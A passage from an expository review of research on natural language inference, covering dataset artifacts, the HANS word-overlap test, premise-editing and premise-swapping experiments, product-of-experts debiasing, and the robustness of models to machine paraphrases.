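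Gardner and colleagues think the slight skews matter anyway. They gave single words as inputs to a model trained on SNLI, and compared the 50 words with the highest z for a label with the 50 that had the lowest. The probability the model gave the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-z words. But a single word is an unusual input for such a model, as they acknowledge, and the model may treat the same word differently in a sentence.

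They also ran the test on a random 24 percent of SNLI and found far fewer skewed words. As they note, this supports their prediction about dataset size, but the writers' habits are the same in the sample as in the full dataset. Cutting a dataset to a quarter halves each word's z on average, so a word with a z of 8 drops to about 4 and the test no longer detects it.

### Removing cues by editing items

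One remedy is to add items that break the pattern. In a local edit, someone makes a small change to an existing item and relabels it. Gardner and colleagues found that whether a set of edited items is free of the original skew depends mainly on what they call edit sensitivity, the proportion of edits that change the label.

Suppose 70 percent of the items containing a given word are positive and 30 percent are negative, and the edits leave that word in place.

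| Proportion of labels changed | Positive share among the edited items |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| 43% | 53% |
| Half | 50% |
| All | 30% |

Suppose 70 of every 100 items are positive and 30 are negative. If half of the labels in each group change, 35 items stay positive and 15 become positive, so 50 of the 100 are now positive. Changing every label reverses the skew, leaving 30 positive and 70 negative.

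Gardner and colleagues prove that, in general, the edited items are balanced in only three cases: the original data had no skew, the edits change the label exactly half of the time, or the word occurs in the edited items only where an editor has inserted it. The third case would require adding every word to items that lack it, which makes no sense for real sentences. They therefore advise editors to change the label about half of the time, whichever words they edit. The proof assumes that edits to different words are independent. Gardner and colleagues concede that no human editing of sentences will satisfy this, and they present the result as guidance rather than a guarantee.

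Two of the contrast sets collected in 2020 fit the prediction. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about paragraphs, the median edit sensitivity across words was 0.43. Many words in the original questions were associated with the answer "yes", while almost none in the edited questions had a detectable association with either answer. In IMDb, a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many words associated with one label as the originals did.

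The proof covers only the edited items, however. If someone keeps the originals as well, changing every label cancels the correlation exactly when there are two labels, because 70/30 and 30/70 average to 50/50. Román Jaimes relies on this kind of cancellation, using a language model to edit the premise so that the label changes while the hypothesis, with its cue, stays the same. For example, "The boys are outside" is no longer entailed once the edited premise puts the boys' trampoline inside. In the combined set, the strongest cue phrases appear with their usual label 50 percent of the time instead of nearly always.

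With three labels, though, 50 percent is still too high. The worked example above had the same share, and z was 10.6. The method did help a small model, raising how often it got both members of a pair right from 63.5 to 81.0 percent. But the same editing procedure produced the training and test pairs, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with that kind of edit.

### Whether every such correlation is spurious

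Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects to treating all single-word correlations alike. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label in sentences like "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" does not change the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The correlation with "pizza" will also fail for reviewers with different tastes, but it is hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" negatively.

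Eisenstein shows that correlations between single words and labels can arise without biased writers. In a toy grammar of positive and negative sentences, the verb phrase and the adjective are both uninformative about the label only if exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones use negation, a balance that real language will almost never have. Even with that balance, deleting a "not" would reverse the sentiment, so a word that is uninformative on its own can still strongly affect the label. Eisenstein concludes that we need knowledge of the task, as well as statistics, to decide which correlations are a problem.

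In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) criticise balancing as a remedy. Their first argument uses a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs once under each label, so the set is balanced for single words, but a model can still memorise the pairs and then get "not very good" wrong. If the pairs were balanced too, a model could learn nothing from these phrases, and if every combination of words were balanced, it could learn nothing from any dataset.

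They also argue that many correlations are useful knowledge. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else should assume so. A dataset balanced to remove this regularity would keep models from learning it.

Balancing labels for single words can make them less balanced for word pairs. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) reweighted SNLI's training items to even out the label shares of 3,866 words at once. The average gap between a word's label shares and an even split fell from 5.7 to 4.0 percentage points, but for a sample of word pairs it rose from 5.9 to 12.2. Models trained on the reweighted data still did better on items where a word had its usual label.

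Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that partial balancing can help. Wu and colleagues, for instance, built a version of SNLI from filtered and machine-generated items in which no feature they tracked had a z-statistic above 17.5. Training on it raised a BERT model's accuracy on SNLI's hard items from 80.3 to 82.8 percent but lowered its accuracy on the full test set from 90.5 to 88.1 percent. The model may have lost useful knowledge, or it may only have stopped using cues that help on the full test set.

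*Competency Problems* partly answers the objection that these correlations can be useful knowledge. Gardner and colleagues agree that a system built to sort film reviews should use "amazing", but they want the correlation removed when the aim is to test whether a machine understands how people express sentiment. This answer works fairly well for test sets but less well for training sets, where they also hope to remove cues. In NLI, the objection is weaker still if we balance only single words. "Gift" and "happy" could each be evenly spread over the labels while a premise about receiving a gift still tended to support a hypothesis about being happy. Serrano and colleagues apply the claim only to NLI and duplicate-question detection, where they consider it "relatively uncontroversial".

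In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) distinguish features that are irrelevant to the label from features that are necessary but not sufficient to predict it. Negation can be the second kind. If the premise says that a sum grows over time, "The differential will not grow" is a contradiction, but without "not" it no longer is. A model should therefore use the word, but only together with the premise.

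The effect of balancing labels also depends on whether a feature is relevant to the label. Joshi and colleagues added "!!", an irrelevant feature, to some MultiNLI hypotheses and balanced the labels. A model trained only on items with the marks did about equally well on items with and without them. They did the same with word overlap between premise and hypothesis, which is relevant to the label, and a model trained on balanced high-overlap items did poorly on low-overlap ones. *UNMASK* (2026) keeps the statistical definition of an artifact as any feature that shifts the probability of a label, but tests separately whether a model relies on it.

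### What this implies for paraphrase

Gardner and colleagues don't discuss paraphrase, but their model suggests that its effect on a cue should depend on why writers rejected some drafts. If writers avoided a particular word under some labels, but not its synonyms, replacing the word with a synonym removes the cue. For example, a sentence reworded as "The bench is unoccupied" no longer contains "nobody", so a classifier that had learned only that word would have no cue to use.

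If a label's definition favors a certain kind of content, every wording of that content will be skewed toward that label. Serrano and colleagues give the example of "favorite", one of SNLI's strongest cues for neutral. A photo caption rarely reveals what anyone prefers, so a hypothesis about a preference is nearly always neutral. Changing "his favorite song" to "the song he likes best" removes the word but keeps the claim about his taste, so a hypothesis-only model that treats the two phrases as equivalent can still guess the label.

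## Whether models that see both sentences rely on the cues

A full-input model can check a claim about someone's favorite song against the premise. It might ignore the cue, always use it, or use it only when the premise is hard to interpret.

A high hypothesis-only score doesn't show which of these happens, just as a low one doesn't show that the dataset is clean.

### Artifacts that need both sentences

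In the artificial version of SNLI described earlier, where the premise is just the name of the label, a premise-only model would find the artifact at once. Feng and colleagues therefore built a second version that defeats hypothesis-only and premise-only models alike. They put one code word (A, C or E) in front of each premise and another (B, D or F) in front of each hypothesis, and chose them so that the pair gives away the label:

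| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **C in the premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in the premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and every column, so a single code word gives no information about the label. If the dataset consists only of these nine pairs, hypothesis-only and premise-only models perform at chance, while a full-input model can label every pair correctly by memorising the table.

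Real SNLI items contain weaker patterns of this kind. Feng and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on the hypothesis plus the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1 percent with the hypothesis alone to 74.6 percent, compared with 88.3 percent for the full input. The gain equals 15 percent of the items that are hard for the hypothesis-only classifier.

In one of these items, the premise is "A young boy hanging on a pole smiling at the camera" and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying". The hypothesis-only classifier answered entailment. With the word "camera" added, the classifier correctly answered contradiction. Feng and colleagues looked up the training items that the classifier represented most similarly to this one and found several with a child smiling at a camera in the premise and a child crying in the hypothesis.

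They call this an artifact because "camera" looks useless to a person, though it does give a slight clue, since people tend to smile at cameras. Guessing from one noun is still far from drawing an inference from the premise. So some items that seem hard because a hypothesis-only model fails on them can be solved with a different shortcut.

The same problem affects datasets built with partial-input models as a filter. SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset, contains wrong answers chosen because they fooled a set of such models, but BERT then solved it easily from the full input. Feng and colleagues conclude that such filtering may make a dataset just difficult enough to fool the filter.

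### Word overlap and HANS

One natural cue in MultiNLI is how many of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. A hypothesis-only model can't use it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives the example "The judge was paid by the actor", which entails "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by checking that the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. But applying the same rule would wrongly label "The actor was paid by the judge" as entailing "The actor paid the judge".

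The overlap rule is usually right on MultiNLI's training data. In 2,419 of the 392,702 items, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, and 2,158 of these (89 percent) are entailments. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise that the hypothesis lacks, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model could therefore keep the overlap rule and add an exception for negation.

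To test for the rule, McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 sentence pairs with complete overlap, half of them entailments and half not. They called the set HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It covers the general rule and two narrower versions:

| Rule | A pair on which the rule fails |
|---|---|
| The premise entails any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
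| The premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| The premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

They also chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any arrangement, so that no hypothesis would sound unlikely on its own.

The four models trained on MultiNLI were nearly perfect on the entailed pairs. On the non-entailed half, where guessing would give 50 percent, they scored below 10 percent in most cases. BERT, which was right on 84 percent of the MultiNLI test set, got every pair that swaps subject and object wrong, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It did best on pairs with clauses introduced by words like "if" and "unless", getting about half of them right.

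HANS is also hard for crowd workers, who averaged 76 percent, while three linguists averaged 97 percent. The crowd workers scored almost the same on entailments (75 percent) and non-entailments (77 percent), whereas the models' errors fell mainly on non-entailments, as they would if the models followed an overlap rule.

BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge to do better. Other researchers had found that it was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues think MultiNLI did too little to train BERT to use this knowledge. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, increasing its size by about 8 percent, BERT did very well on HANS.

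However, some of that improvement came from learning the templates. When the added data included non-entailed passive sentences but no entailed ones, BERT scored 0 percent on the entailed passives. It had apparently learned a new shortcut, that passive premises never entail anything.

The overlap problem persists in later models. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 premises like "The girl who greets the dog laughs" and paired each with one hypothesis that is entailed ("The girl laughs") and one that is not entailed ("The dog laughs"). A fine-tuned RoBERTa was right on 65.5 percent of the pairs, compared with the 50 percent it would get by always answering entailment.

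Neither test can measure how much of a model's score on an ordinary test set depends on overlap. Complete overlap occurs in only 0.6 percent of MultiNLI's training items, so a model could fail all the difficult cases and lose hardly any accuracy on an ordinary test set.

### Editing the premise and keeping the hypothesis

To test whether full-input models ignore the premise, Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote the context of an item so that the correct label changed, but left the target unchanged. In one SNLI item, the premise describes a little girl walking an ox in a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The edited premise describes the ox carrying her through the middle of the Sahara, which entails the hypothesis.

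They wanted items that were likely to contain cues, so they chose test items that either a partial-input RoBERTa or a bag-of-words model had labelled correctly. The bag-of-words model was a fastText classifier that received the whole item.

One of them then edited 300 SNLI items, 50 for each of the six possible label changes, and 300 defeasible NLI items. In the defeasible items, the edits changed the hypothesis but not the update. For example, the update "Blackout curtains cover the windows" makes it less likely that a concert is being held at night, but more likely that it is being held during the day.

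They ran a RoBERTa model trained on unedited full items on the new set:

| Original label | New label | RoBERTa accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 0.76 |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 0.76 |
| Neutral | Entailment | 0.42 |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 0.78 |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 0.90 |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 0.78 |
| Weakener | Strengthener | 0.76 |
| Strengthener | Weakener | 0.75 |

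The six SNLI figures average 73 percent. If RoBERTa had answered from the hypothesis as the partial-input model did, it would have mislabeled almost all the items that the partial-input model had solved, because their labels had changed.

RoBERTa's accuracy fell 18 points, from 91 percent on the ordinary SNLI test set to 73 percent on the edited items. But the edited items are also hard for people. When the second author labelled them without seeing the intended labels, agreement on the SNLI items was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa. With three balanced labels, that is about 85 percent raw agreement, so RoBERTa was perhaps 12 points behind a careful reader.

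The change from neutral to entailment is the clear exception. RoBERTa got only 21 of those 50 items right, although Srikanth and Rudinger describe its accuracy as consistently above 70 percent. A neutral hypothesis usually contains an added detail, such as a purpose, and the model may have learned to treat such details as signs of neutral. However, its predictions changed from neutral readily enough when the new label was contradiction, which counts against this explanation. It's also difficult to write a premise that fully establishes someone's purpose, so some of the new entailment labels may be debatable. Fifty items aren't enough to decide between these explanations.

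The bag-of-words model scored 16 percent on the edited SNLI items and 24.3 percent on the defeasible ones, well below the chance levels of 33 and 50 percent. The editors had therefore not added obvious words that revealed the new labels. The low scores were partly due to how the items were selected, though, since many were included because this model had given the old label.

Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input baselines are only "agnostic warning signs" about full-input models. They also point out that inference requires using the whole input, but that using it is not enough. For example, a model that applies the overlap rule uses both sentences without doing inference.

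### Swapping in an unrelated premise

Editing items by hand is slow, and this study covered one model and two datasets. Elazar and colleagues used an automatic test on ten datasets and got more mixed results. They took each item that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction and replaced its premise with the premise of another item chosen at random. The two sentences are then almost always unrelated, so the correct answer becomes neutral. They used five random premises per item and defined the model's attentiveness as the percentage of its answers that changed.

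| Dataset | Lead of the best partial-input model over the majority class | Attentiveness of fine-tuned full-input models |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 10.5 points | 97.0–100% |
| MultiNLI | 26.3 points | 46.9–81.8% |
| Three reading-comprehension datasets | 32–71 points | above 95% |

RTE is an older entailment dataset with two labels. In the reading-comprehension datasets, a model must find the answer to a question in a passage or report that the passage doesn't contain one. These datasets have the largest partial-input scores, yet full-input models trained on them nearly always detected when the passage no longer matched the question. So a strong cue in the data doesn't predict how much a full-input model will rely on it. Weak cues are more informative, since models were mostly attentive where the partial-input lead was under ten points.

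The low MultiNLI figures do not necessarily contradict Srikanth and Rudinger's result, because the two studies tested different datasets. Elazar and colleagues had to drop SNLI because so many of its captions describe similar scenes. When they checked 50 random SNLI pairs by hand, only 70 percent were neutral. In one pair, the premise described a man at a chalkboard and the hypothesis described a person with a big bag walking over rough ground. That pair counts as a contradiction because SNLI assumes both sentences describe the same photo.

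The MultiNLI figures may also overstate how much models rely on cues. MultiNLI's writers saw the premise, so its neutral hypotheses are usually about the same subject as the premise. A model trained on it may never have learned to label unrelated sentences neutral, and may label them contradictions instead. Such a model would keep its answer on every item it had first labelled a contradiction and change it on every item it had first labelled an entailment. Its attentiveness would be about 50 percent even though it compared the sentences every time. On RTE, which has only two labels, a model that behaved this way would get a perfect score.

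This can't be the whole explanation, because models were mostly attentive on WANLI, which also has three labels. But another result fits it well. Elazar and colleagues added MultiNLI hypotheses with random premises to the training data, labelled neutral. These examples of unrelated pairs were enough to raise the attentiveness of one model, T5-large, from 71.5 to 99.7 percent, while its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI items stayed at 89.3 percent.

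Elazar and colleagues prompted GPT-3 instead of fine-tuning it. Its attentiveness fell as they added MultiNLI examples to the prompt, from 92.9 percent with none to 62.0 percent with nine, even though the examples improved its accuracy. They suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised parts of the benchmark.

The test can also miss shortcuts. As they point out, a model that relies on word overlap would pass almost perfectly, because two random sentences share few words.

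### Replacing the premise with "Something is happening"

Ignatev and colleagues took 276 easy and 285 hard SNLI hypotheses and replaced every premise with "Something is happening," a normal English sentence that gives almost no information. They then counted how often a fine-tuned RoBERTa still gave the original label.

| Premise | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.9% | 83.1% |
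| "Something is happening." | 51.4% | 28.1% |

With this premise, nearly every hypothesis is neutral. A model that relied entirely on the premise would answer neutral almost every time and match the original label on about a third of the items in each set. One that relied entirely on the hypothesis would do about as well on the easy items as before.

RoBERTa's score of 51.4 percent on the easy items is between these two, and closer to a third. Its score on the hard items was slightly below a third, as we would expect if the model sometimes followed the cues, because cues in those items usually point to the wrong label. Ignatev and colleagues take the 23-point gap between the two sets as evidence of a substantial bias towards the hypothesis.

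The gap shows that RoBERTa had learned cues and used them when the premise gave no useful information. This is better evidence than Tsuchiya's earlier test with blanked-out premises, because the model at least received a real sentence. The gap doesn't show how often RoBERTa uses the cues when the premise is informative, and the original premises did raise its accuracy on the easy items by 47 points.

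Ignatev and colleagues also tried a system that turns the premise into a picture and asks GPT-4o whether the hypothesis fits it. Its gap was only 8.5 points, but it was less accurate with the original premises, scoring 90.6 percent on easy items and 74.7 percent on hard ones. It did especially badly on neutral hypotheses, because a picture has to show details that a sentence can leave out.

### Training a model not to use a cue

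All these tests change the input to a trained model. Researchers can also change the training so that learning a cue no longer helps the model, then check whether it behaves differently.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first tested a cue they had planted. They put a 0, 1 or 2 in front of each MultiNLI hypothesis so that the number matched the label 80 percent of the time. A model trained normally on both sentences scored 86.5 percent when the test items followed the same pattern, but 69.4 percent when the numbers were random. A model trained with random numbers scored 78.9 percent. The first model had relied on the cue and learned less about inference as a result.

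They then tried to prevent this with a product of experts, in which two models make a joint prediction. One is a weak model that has access only to the cue, such as a hypothesis-only model. The other is the main model, which gets the full input. For each label, the joint probability is

p̂(label) = p(label) × b(label) / Σₖ p(k) × b(k)

Here p is the main model's probability, b is the weak model's probability, and the sum over all labels k makes the results add up to 1. Training adjusts the main model to make the joint prediction correct. Afterwards the researchers use the main model alone.

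Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, explain why this works by looking at the gradient, the quantity that determines how much each item changes the main model. The push towards the correct label is proportional to 1 − p̂(correct label). Suppose the correct label is contradiction and the main model, at the start of training, gives each label a probability of one third:

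| Weak model's probability for contradiction | Joint probability | Push on the main model | Push in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

If the hypothesis contains "nobody" and the weak model assigns 90 percent probability to the correct label, the main model learns very little from the item. It learns most from items on which the weak model assigns high probability to a wrong label. If the hypothesis contains no useful cue, the main model trains on the item as usual.

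In Clark and colleagues' experiment with the planted numbers, this raised accuracy on the random test from 69.4 to 76.3 percent, most of the way to 78.9.

A simpler method weights each item by 1 − b(correct label). It did almost as well here but failed when the number usually ruled out one label instead of pointing to the right one. In that case, the weak model gave the correct label a probability of about one half on nearly every item, so the weights were nearly equal. The product still helped because it uses the weak model's probabilities for all the labels.

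The product formula assumes that, once the label is known, the cue carries no further information about the rest of the item. Real cues often violate this. In another experiment, Clark and colleagues added a second marker that showed when the number was unreliable. On those items, the main model learned to lower the probability of whatever label the number indicated, to cancel out the weak model's mistakes. Used alone, the main model gave that label a probability of 22.5 percent, when an unbiased model would have given it about 33 percent. This was fixed when the main model could set the weak model's weight on each item.

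### Results on natural cues

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a hypothesis-only model as the weak model and improved accuracy on SNLI's hard items by 4.8 points for the older InferSent but only 1.6 points for BERT. Either BERT had relied less on the hypothesis cues, or the method removed only part of its reliance.

The gains are larger for word overlap. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, compared several methods for BERT, including their own, InterpoLL. InterpoLL first uses a small model to find the training items that shortcuts get wrong. When the main model trains on any other item, InterpoLL takes the model's internal representation of that item and mixes in some of the representation of a shortcut-defying item with the same label.

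| Training method | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9% | 62.4% |
| Product of experts | 83.8% | 69.7% |
| InterpoLL | 84.6% | 75.6% |

Both methods improve HANS scores without adding any HANS-like sentences to the training data, so BERT must be able to learn more from MultiNLI than it does in ordinary training. The product of experts lowers the MultiNLI score by about a point. Clark and colleagues expected this loss, because cues help on ordinary test items. They also note that the method in effect shrinks the training set, since the main model learns little from items that the weak model already gets right.

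Larger models do better on HANS even with ordinary training. T5-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters compared with about 110 million for BERT, scored 78.9 percent, and InterpoLL raised this to 84.5 percent.

Korakakis and colleagues also measured how easily they could detect shortcuts in a model's internal representations. Word overlap was easier to detect after product-of-experts training than after ordinary training (3.9 against 2.9 on their scale), even though the model did better on HANS. Finding a cue in a model's representations is therefore poor evidence that the model's answers depend on it. With InterpoLL, the score for overlap was 2.7, about the same as with ordinary training.

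Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, reports a more direct measure for SNLI. A small ELECTRA model's predictions matched those of a hypothesis-only model on 49.85 percent of items after ordinary training and 45.00 percent after training meant to reduce reliance on the cues. Its accuracy fell only from 89.30 to 89.10 percent.

This is weak evidence of reduced reliance. A perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model exactly as often as the hypothesis-only model is right, so interpreting the agreement figures requires knowing the hypothesis-only model's accuracy. Mathew gives this accuracy as 45.8 percent in one place and 57.7 percent in others. If it is 45.8 percent, the model with ordinary training agreed about four points more often than a perfect model would, and the new training removed that excess. If it is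 57.7 percent, there was no excess to remove.

Despite its name, Mathew's method also doesn't multiply probabilities. It gives less weight to any item on which the hypothesis-only model is confident, whether that model is right or wrong. In a true product of experts, the items on which that model is confidently wrong influence training the most.

### What follows about ordinary full-input models

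The edited premises show that models trained on SNLI use the premise, but HANS and the uninformative premise show that such training leaves them with shortcuts. A full-input model can use the premise for most of its answers and still fall back on a cue when the premise is uninformative, or when a familiar pattern such as complete overlap suggests the wrong label.

How often this happens depends on the dataset, the cue and the model.

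## Machine paraphrases of entailment test items

A paraphrase test needs many reworded items that keep their labels. Writing them by hand is slow, so several groups have used programs to reword items. These programs make mistakes, and the results depend a good deal on how the researchers filtered out the bad paraphrases.

### PaRTE

Verma and colleagues built their test set, PaRTE, from the two-label items of three RTE competitions held between 2005 and 2007. The rewording took four steps:

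1. A T5 language model fine-tuned to paraphrase wrote three new versions of each premise and each hypothesis in 2,400 pairs, which made 14,400 sentences.
2. Verma and colleagues discarded versions that were too close to the original. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of words two sentences share divided by the number of different words in the two together, and set the limit at 0.75. Only 2,449 sentences were left.
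3. Crowd workers rated how well each sentence kept the original meaning and marked the ungrammatical ones. This left 550 premises and 800 hypotheses.
4. The researchers checked the resulting pairs themselves and removed 52 in which the rewording might have changed the label.

The final set has 1,126 pairs. In 402 of them only the premise is new, in 602 only the hypothesis, and in 122 both. The grammar check was included because bad grammar had revealed the label in datasets like FN+.

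A paraphrase that passes every step can still differ slightly in meaning from the original. In the item about security at the G8 summit, the paraphrase changes the premise that the cost "is expected to top $150 million" to say that it "will top" that sum. This removes the uncertainty, but the label is still correct because the hypothesis is only that the money will probably be spent.

Verma and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI, with the neutral and contradiction labels merged into "not entailed". They also prompted GPT-3 without giving it any examples. The simplest of the four, a bag-of-words model, averaged the word vectors of each sentence. Another, a BiLSTM, was an LSTM that read each sentence in both directions.

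| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reworded | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 53.99% | 54.70% | 82 | 90 | 15.27% |
| BiLSTM | 51.59% | 51.24% | 96 | 92 | 16.69% |
| BERT | 72.11% | 72.55% | 51 | 56 | 9.50% |
| GPT-3 | 80.90% | 79.12% | 67 | 47 | 10.12% |
| RoBERTa | 83.83% | 82.59% | 52 | 38 | 7.99% |

With two labels, every changed prediction goes either from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so the number of each can be calculated from the percentages. BERT's predictions changed on 107 pairs, 51 from right to wrong and 56 from wrong to right, and its accuracy rose by 0.4 points. The flip rate in the last column is the share of predictions that changed, so it includes all 107.

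The gains and losses nearly cancel out, which is a little surprising because RoBERTa had answered 944 items correctly and only 182 incorrectly. If it had changed 8 percent of the answers in each group, its accuracy would have fallen by more than five points. Instead, it changed 5.5 percent of its right answers and 20.9 percent of its wrong ones. The model probably had lower confidence in the answers it got wrong, though Verma and colleagues left the analysis of confidence to later work.

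The flip rate can mislead too when read on its own. A program that always answered "entailed" would have a flip rate of zero. The bag-of-words model and the BiLSTM were barely more accurate than guessing, but they kept the same answer on more than 83 percent of the pairs, compared with half for a coin toss.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found much the same on factual questions and maths problems with 13 language models. Paraphrasing typically moved accuracy by no more than five points, but it changed the grade on up to 23 percent of the questions. Taking GPT-3.5's most frequent result across the wordings of each TruthfulQA question gave accuracy half a point higher than the original wording did, but changed the result on 16.5 percent of the questions. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), which concerns a task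 close to NLI, also counts changes in both directions.

### Banning the most informative word

Hu, Khayrallah and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Lexically Constrained Decoding for Translation and Monolingual Rewriting*, used a rewriting program that accepts a list of words to avoid. For each sentence in MultiNLI, they banned the word with the highest inverse document frequency (IDF):

IDF(word) = log ( number of sentences / number of sentences containing the word )

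Rare words have a high IDF and usually carry much of a sentence's content. Without such a word, the program had to express the idea another way. On average, about a third of the words in a rewording were not in the original.

Hu and colleagues gave each rewording the original item's label without checking the items one by one, but they asked crowd workers to judge a sample of 800 reworded sentences. The average score for similarity in meaning was 81.7 out of 100, and 9 percent of the sentences were ungrammatical or made no sense. Sentences with these faults remain in the test, along with any rewordings that changed the correct label.

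A model trained on the original MultiNLI, with an accuracy of about 75 percent, changed its predictions as follows:

| Reworded part | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | One wrong label to the other | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | 5.84% | 4.23% | 1.42% | 11.49% |
| Hypothesis | 8.44% | 5.33% | 2.00% | 15.77% |
| Both | 9.67% | 6.08% | 2.30% | 18.05% |

With three labels, a model can also switch between two wrong answers without changing its accuracy. Rewording both sentences changed the most predictions, as it did on PaRTE. The difference on PaRTE was about five points for BERT and RoBERTa, but that is only six of 122 predictions, so the much larger MultiNLI sample is better evidence.

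The model lost more right answers than it gained, and Hu and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the paraphrases. They point out that combining its predictions for an original item and three rewordings made it slightly more accurate. Training on the rewordings as well raised its test score from 74.7 to 75.2. If most of the rewordings had meant something different, neither step should have helped.

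This shows that most of the rewordings were good enough. But the net loss with both sentences reworded was only 3.6 points, and label changes in a few percent of items could account for much of it. The combined prediction also used weights tuned on the development set, which could be lower for the rewordings than for the original.

Adding ELMo, a set of pre-trained word representations, raised the model's accuracy by about a point but did not make it more consistent. When both sentences were reworded, 19.3 percent of its predictions changed, compared with 18.1 percent without ELMo.

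### Letting the tested model approve the paraphrases

Two sentences that entail each other are true in the same situations, so mutual entailment is a natural test of whether one paraphrases the other. *Extracting and filtering paraphrases by bridging natural language inference and paraphrasing* (2021) uses an NLI model in this way to collect paraphrases from NLI datasets. In *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024) used mutual entailment to filter paraphrases for a robustness test, and checked for it with the same model they were testing.

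They started with items that a model had labelled correctly and asked Flan-T5, a language model trained to follow instructions, to rephrase the hypothesis. They kept a rewording only if the tested model predicted entailment in both directions between it and the original. Once they had five, they substituted each for the original hypothesis and checked whether the model's label changed.

This design is useful because a changed label shows an inconsistency even if the paraphrase is poor. If the premise entails the original hypothesis and the original entails the rewording, the premise must entail the rewording, so a model that labels the first two pairs as entailment but not the third is inconsistent.

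The filter also let through very few bad paraphrases. Two annotators judged 99 percent of a sample of 100 to be equivalent to the original. But the rewordings were very close to the originals. MultiNLI hypotheses averaged 14.3 tokens, of which 13.3 also appeared in the rewording, giving a Jaccard index of roughly 0.87. A typical pair would therefore have exceeded PaRTE's limit of 0.75.

More importantly, the filter can exclude the kind of rewording that the model would get wrong. A model that doesn't know the word "unoccupied" is unlikely to judge "The bench is unoccupied" equivalent to "Nobody is sitting on the bench", so the filter will probably discard that rewording before the test begins.

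Requiring mutual entailment would exclude many ordinary paraphrases, even with a perfect judge. In *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022), annotators found mutual entailment in only 64 percent of the pairs they marked as paraphrases. In another 28 percent, the entailment held in one direction only. For example, "will top $150 million" entails "will be expensive", but not the reverse. Srikanth and colleagues call mutual entailment an extremely stringent filter. They also found that models were generally more consistent on machine paraphrases than on human ones.

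Arakelyan and colleagues tested six models, all trained on MultiNLI. On average, at least one of the five rewordings changed the model's label for 12.9 percent of the MultiNLI items and 16.5 percent of the SNLI items. These figures can't be compared directly with PaRTE's, because five rewordings give a model five chances to fail. For RoBERTa-large, the MultiNLI figure was 11.6 percent. Its rate per rewording would be between 2.3 percent, if only one rewording changed the label for each of those items, and 11.6 percent, if all five did. On PaRTE, RoBERTa lost 5.5 percent of its right answers, which is within that range.

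The figures also aren't losses in accuracy, although Arakelyan and colleagues describe them as performance degradation. They left out the items that the model first got wrong, so the only change a rewording could make was to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

On ANLI, a dataset written to fool NLI models, the averages were between 41 and 49 percent. But the models had originally answered only about a quarter to a half of those items correctly, and guessing would get a third. Many of the right answers must have been lucky guesses, as Arakelyan and colleagues also suspect, so it isn't surprising that they changed easily.

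They report that about half of the changes on MultiNLI were to the opposite label, but their strict measure counts every change away from neutral, which has no opposite. Among entailed items, 13.4 percent had at least one changed label, but only 2.8 percent ever changed to contradiction. Among contradictions, 11.2 percent had at least one changed label, and 3.7 percent changed to entailment. Most of the entailed and contradictory items that changed moved only to neutral.

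### Emoji and filler words

People also change the form of a sentence without rephrasing it, for example by writing "gonna" or using an emoji instead of a noun. In *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, Aluguvelly (2026) applied such changes to SNLI and MultiNLI with fixed word lists. Slang and emoji replaced words in both the premise and the hypothesis. Filler expressions such as "tbh", "deadass" (seriously) and "no cap" (no lie) went at the end of the hypothesis.

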